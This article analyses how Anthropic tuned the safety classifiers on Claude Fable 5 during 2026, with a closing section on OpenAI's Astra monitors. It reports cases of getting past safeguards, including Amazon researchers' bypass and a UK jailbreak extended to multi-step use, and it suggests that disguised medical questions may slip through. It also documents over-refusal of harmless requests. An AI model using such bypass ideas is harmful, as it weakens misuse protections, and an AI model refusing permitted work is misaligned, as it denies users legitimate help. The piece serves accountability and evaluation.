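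Critics' broader case for disclosure was that a tool should either do what the user asks or tell the user that it won't, Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, called the policy "anti-science". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, argued that "secret sabotage" strengthened the view that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for frontier research while weakening it for others. Making the filter visible doesn't answer Howard's objection. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* adds that critics feared the secrecy especially would hinder academic research.

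Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives as it refined the classifiers, but it didn't publish rates for the hidden and visible versions, so outsiders can't tell how much the switch reduced accuracy.

### The June 30 cybersecurity filter

On June 12, the US government put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. The order required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals off both models. The company couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new cybersecurity classifier.

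The new classifier blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. That figure is recall on one method Anthropic had trained the classifier to catch, so it doesn't show how well the classifier handles new ones. The self-trained detector that Piet and colleagues tested did far worse on unfamiliar attack methods than on familiar ones.

In return, Anthropic said, the classifier would flag more benign requests during routine coding and debugging, but the company didn't say how many more. AInauten's *Fable 5 Returns with Stricter Safeguards and Opus Fallbacks* reports that the model scored about 10 points lower on the Apex Sway benchmark than in June. That figure is second-hand, and a benchmark score doesn't measure how often the classifier interrupted ordinary programmers.

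According to Anthropic, the extra flags prevented little harm. When the company tested weaker models, several found the same vulnerabilities, and all of them, including Opus 4.8, could write the same demonstration of an exploit. Opus 4.8 answers when Fable 5's filter blocks a request, so someone using the technique might still get the same help unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards stopped it.

A minor bypass may still be worth blocking, because attackers can build on it. The UK testers took about two days to turn a jailbreak for single questions into one that sometimes worked over several steps. Anthropic has proposed that companies grade jailbreaks by how much capability they unlock, how many tasks they work on, how easily someone could turn them into an attack and how easy they are to find. A team could use these grades to decide whether blocking a bypass justifies more false positives for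 everyone, though they would depend heavily on judgment.

### The August biology update

Users found that the filters blocked harmless requests. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* lists bug reports about blocked harmless messages and a refusal to edit an application security architect's résumé. *‘Access versus catastrophe’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some sessions stopped mid-task and that the biology filter became a running joke. One user complained that Fable 5 still wouldn't explain how babies are made. Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, also called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

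On August 7, Anthropic announced a new biology classifier that had reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company rewrote the rules in the classifier's constitution and spelled out harmless uses in detail, asked experts for feedback, produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. Questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork should now get through far more often. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back, now to the newer Claude Opus 5.

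Anthropic defended starting with such a broad filter by arguing that waiting for a more precise one would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including people who never ask about biology. It also argued that misuse in biology could be catastrophic, which justified wrongly blocking many requests to avoid missing a dangerous one.

A higher threshold could produce an 85% drop in fallbacks by letting more harmful requests through, so the drop alone doesn't prove that a filter has improved. On Berlin's converted scale, raising the threshold by about 0.16 would cut false positives by 85%. Anthropic's retraining is better evidence of improvement. The company says it verified that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but it gives no recall figures from before or after the change. The update also narrowed the margin, so an attacker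 who disguises a dangerous question as a medical one may now find it easier to get past the filter.

Anthropic has described the 85% reduction in two ways. In August, it said the figure covered all biology-related fallbacks, but in September it described a reduction in how often the filter fired on benign questions about elementary biology and medicine. Suppose the old filter caused 1,000 fallbacks, 900 of them on elementary questions and 100 on research. An 85% cut would leave 150 fallbacks if it applied to all of them, but 235 if it applied only to those on elementary questions.

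Anthropic counts a false positive when the classifier fires on content outside the categories it is meant to block. Those categories include dual-use research, so when a vaccine researcher's request falls back, Anthropic counts it as a correct block even if the research is legitimate.

### Fable 5.1 and later

Anthropic loosened the cybersecurity filter on September 1, when it released Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* promises around 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code, its coding tool. Part of the reduction comes from a policy change that allows Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code. The model still hands off requests to write exploits, attack a network to test it, or scan compiled programs for flaws. Two months before the release, Anthropic had trained a classifier specifically to stop a technique for finding vulnerabilities.

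The announcement also describes the change as 60% fewer false positives, which isn't the same as 60% fewer interventions. If 30 of every 100 old interventions were for vulnerability discovery, allowing it would remove those 30 without making the classifier more accurate. The filter would have to avoid another 30 of the remaining 70 (43%) to reach a 60% reduction overall. Anthropic didn't publish the actual split.

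If the baseline is the stricter filter introduced on June 30, some of the reduction only reverses the increase that filter caused. For example, if the June filter had raised interventions from 100 to 150, a 60% cut would leave 60, which is 40% below the original level.

Customers had been asking for this. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, as saying his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. Anthropic had told Axios in June that it was starting conservatively and would improve the safeguards over time.

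Cybersecurity probably still has the least precise filter. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the company charges for some requests that it blocks before the model answers, to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards. As of September, it charged only for biology, distillation and frontier AI development, where its false positive rates were lowest, and not for cybersecurity, the only other category listed. The charge is a small deterrent for short prompts. At Fable 5.1's price of $10 per million input tokens, 10,000 blocked prompts of 1,000 tokens each would cost an attacker about $100, if the charge covers only the input.

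Anthropic also lets security teams and life scientists apply to verification programmes that give them access to Mythos models with fewer restrictions. This lowers the false positive rate for specialists without raising the threshold for everyone, and it is harder to exploit than relaxing the filter for anyone who claims to be a chemist. But scientists who can't get into a programme still face the ordinary filter.

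The later Fable 5.2 still sends many flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and many biology requests to Opus 5. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, gives no new false positive figure.

### Which changes improved the filters

| Date in 2026 | Change | What Anthropic reported | Likely effect on errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Wide margin, with almost all biology blocked | Fallbacks in under 5% of sessions | Fewer misses, more wrong blocks |
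| June 11 | Hidden safeguard made visible | A warning of more false positives | More wrong blocks, but users can see them |
| June 30 | New cybersecurity classifier | Over 99% of uses of one bypass blocked | Fewer misses, more wrong blocks |
| August 7 | Biology rules rewritten and classifier retrained | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks | Better, if recall held up |
| September 1 | Vulnerability discovery allowed and filter refined | Around 60% fewer interventions per Claude Code session | Partly a looser policy, partly better accuracy |

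The August update is the most likely to have been a real improvement, because Anthropic changed what the classifier had learned and not just how readily it fired. The June 30 update also involved retraining, but Anthropic described it as reducing one kind of error while increasing another.

Anthropic didn't report recall on live misuse or the precision of its blocks with any of these changes. Live recall is very hard to measure, but precision is much easier. Reviewers could label 500 randomly chosen fallbacks and estimate the harmful share to within about 4 percentage points. Anthropic should have the data, since it generally keeps Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, partly to find false positives. It could also run the old and new filters on the same set of disguised attacks at each update and publish both catch rates. This would show whether the 85% drop in biology fallbacks came with a drop in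 the share of known attacks caught, though it wouldn't measure live recall.

### OpenAI's safeguards for Astra

OpenAI made a similar choice in September with GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated as having a critical level of cybersecurity capability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warned that the safeguards would cause more friction at launch than the company ultimately wanted, and that they might slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long-running tasks and work that didn't seem related to cybersecurity. OpenAI said it would keep calibrating the safeguards to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

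Some of these interruptions have a different cause from Fable 5's fallbacks. Besides looking for users who want to do harm, OpenAI monitors whether Astra itself is taking unauthorized actions. When this monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue. When a developer uses the model through the API, the task stops, so a false positive that would delay a ChatGPT user by a few seconds can end a developer's overnight job.

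OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra also refuses a wider range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. This should inconvenience fewer people than refusing that wider range for everyone, provided that OpenAI flags the right users. OpenAI reports that Astra handles unsafe requests better than its predecessor and refuses fewer harmless ones, but these results cover only the model's own answers, not the separate monitors that can interrupt it. Neither post gives the rate at which the monitors stop legitimate tasks.
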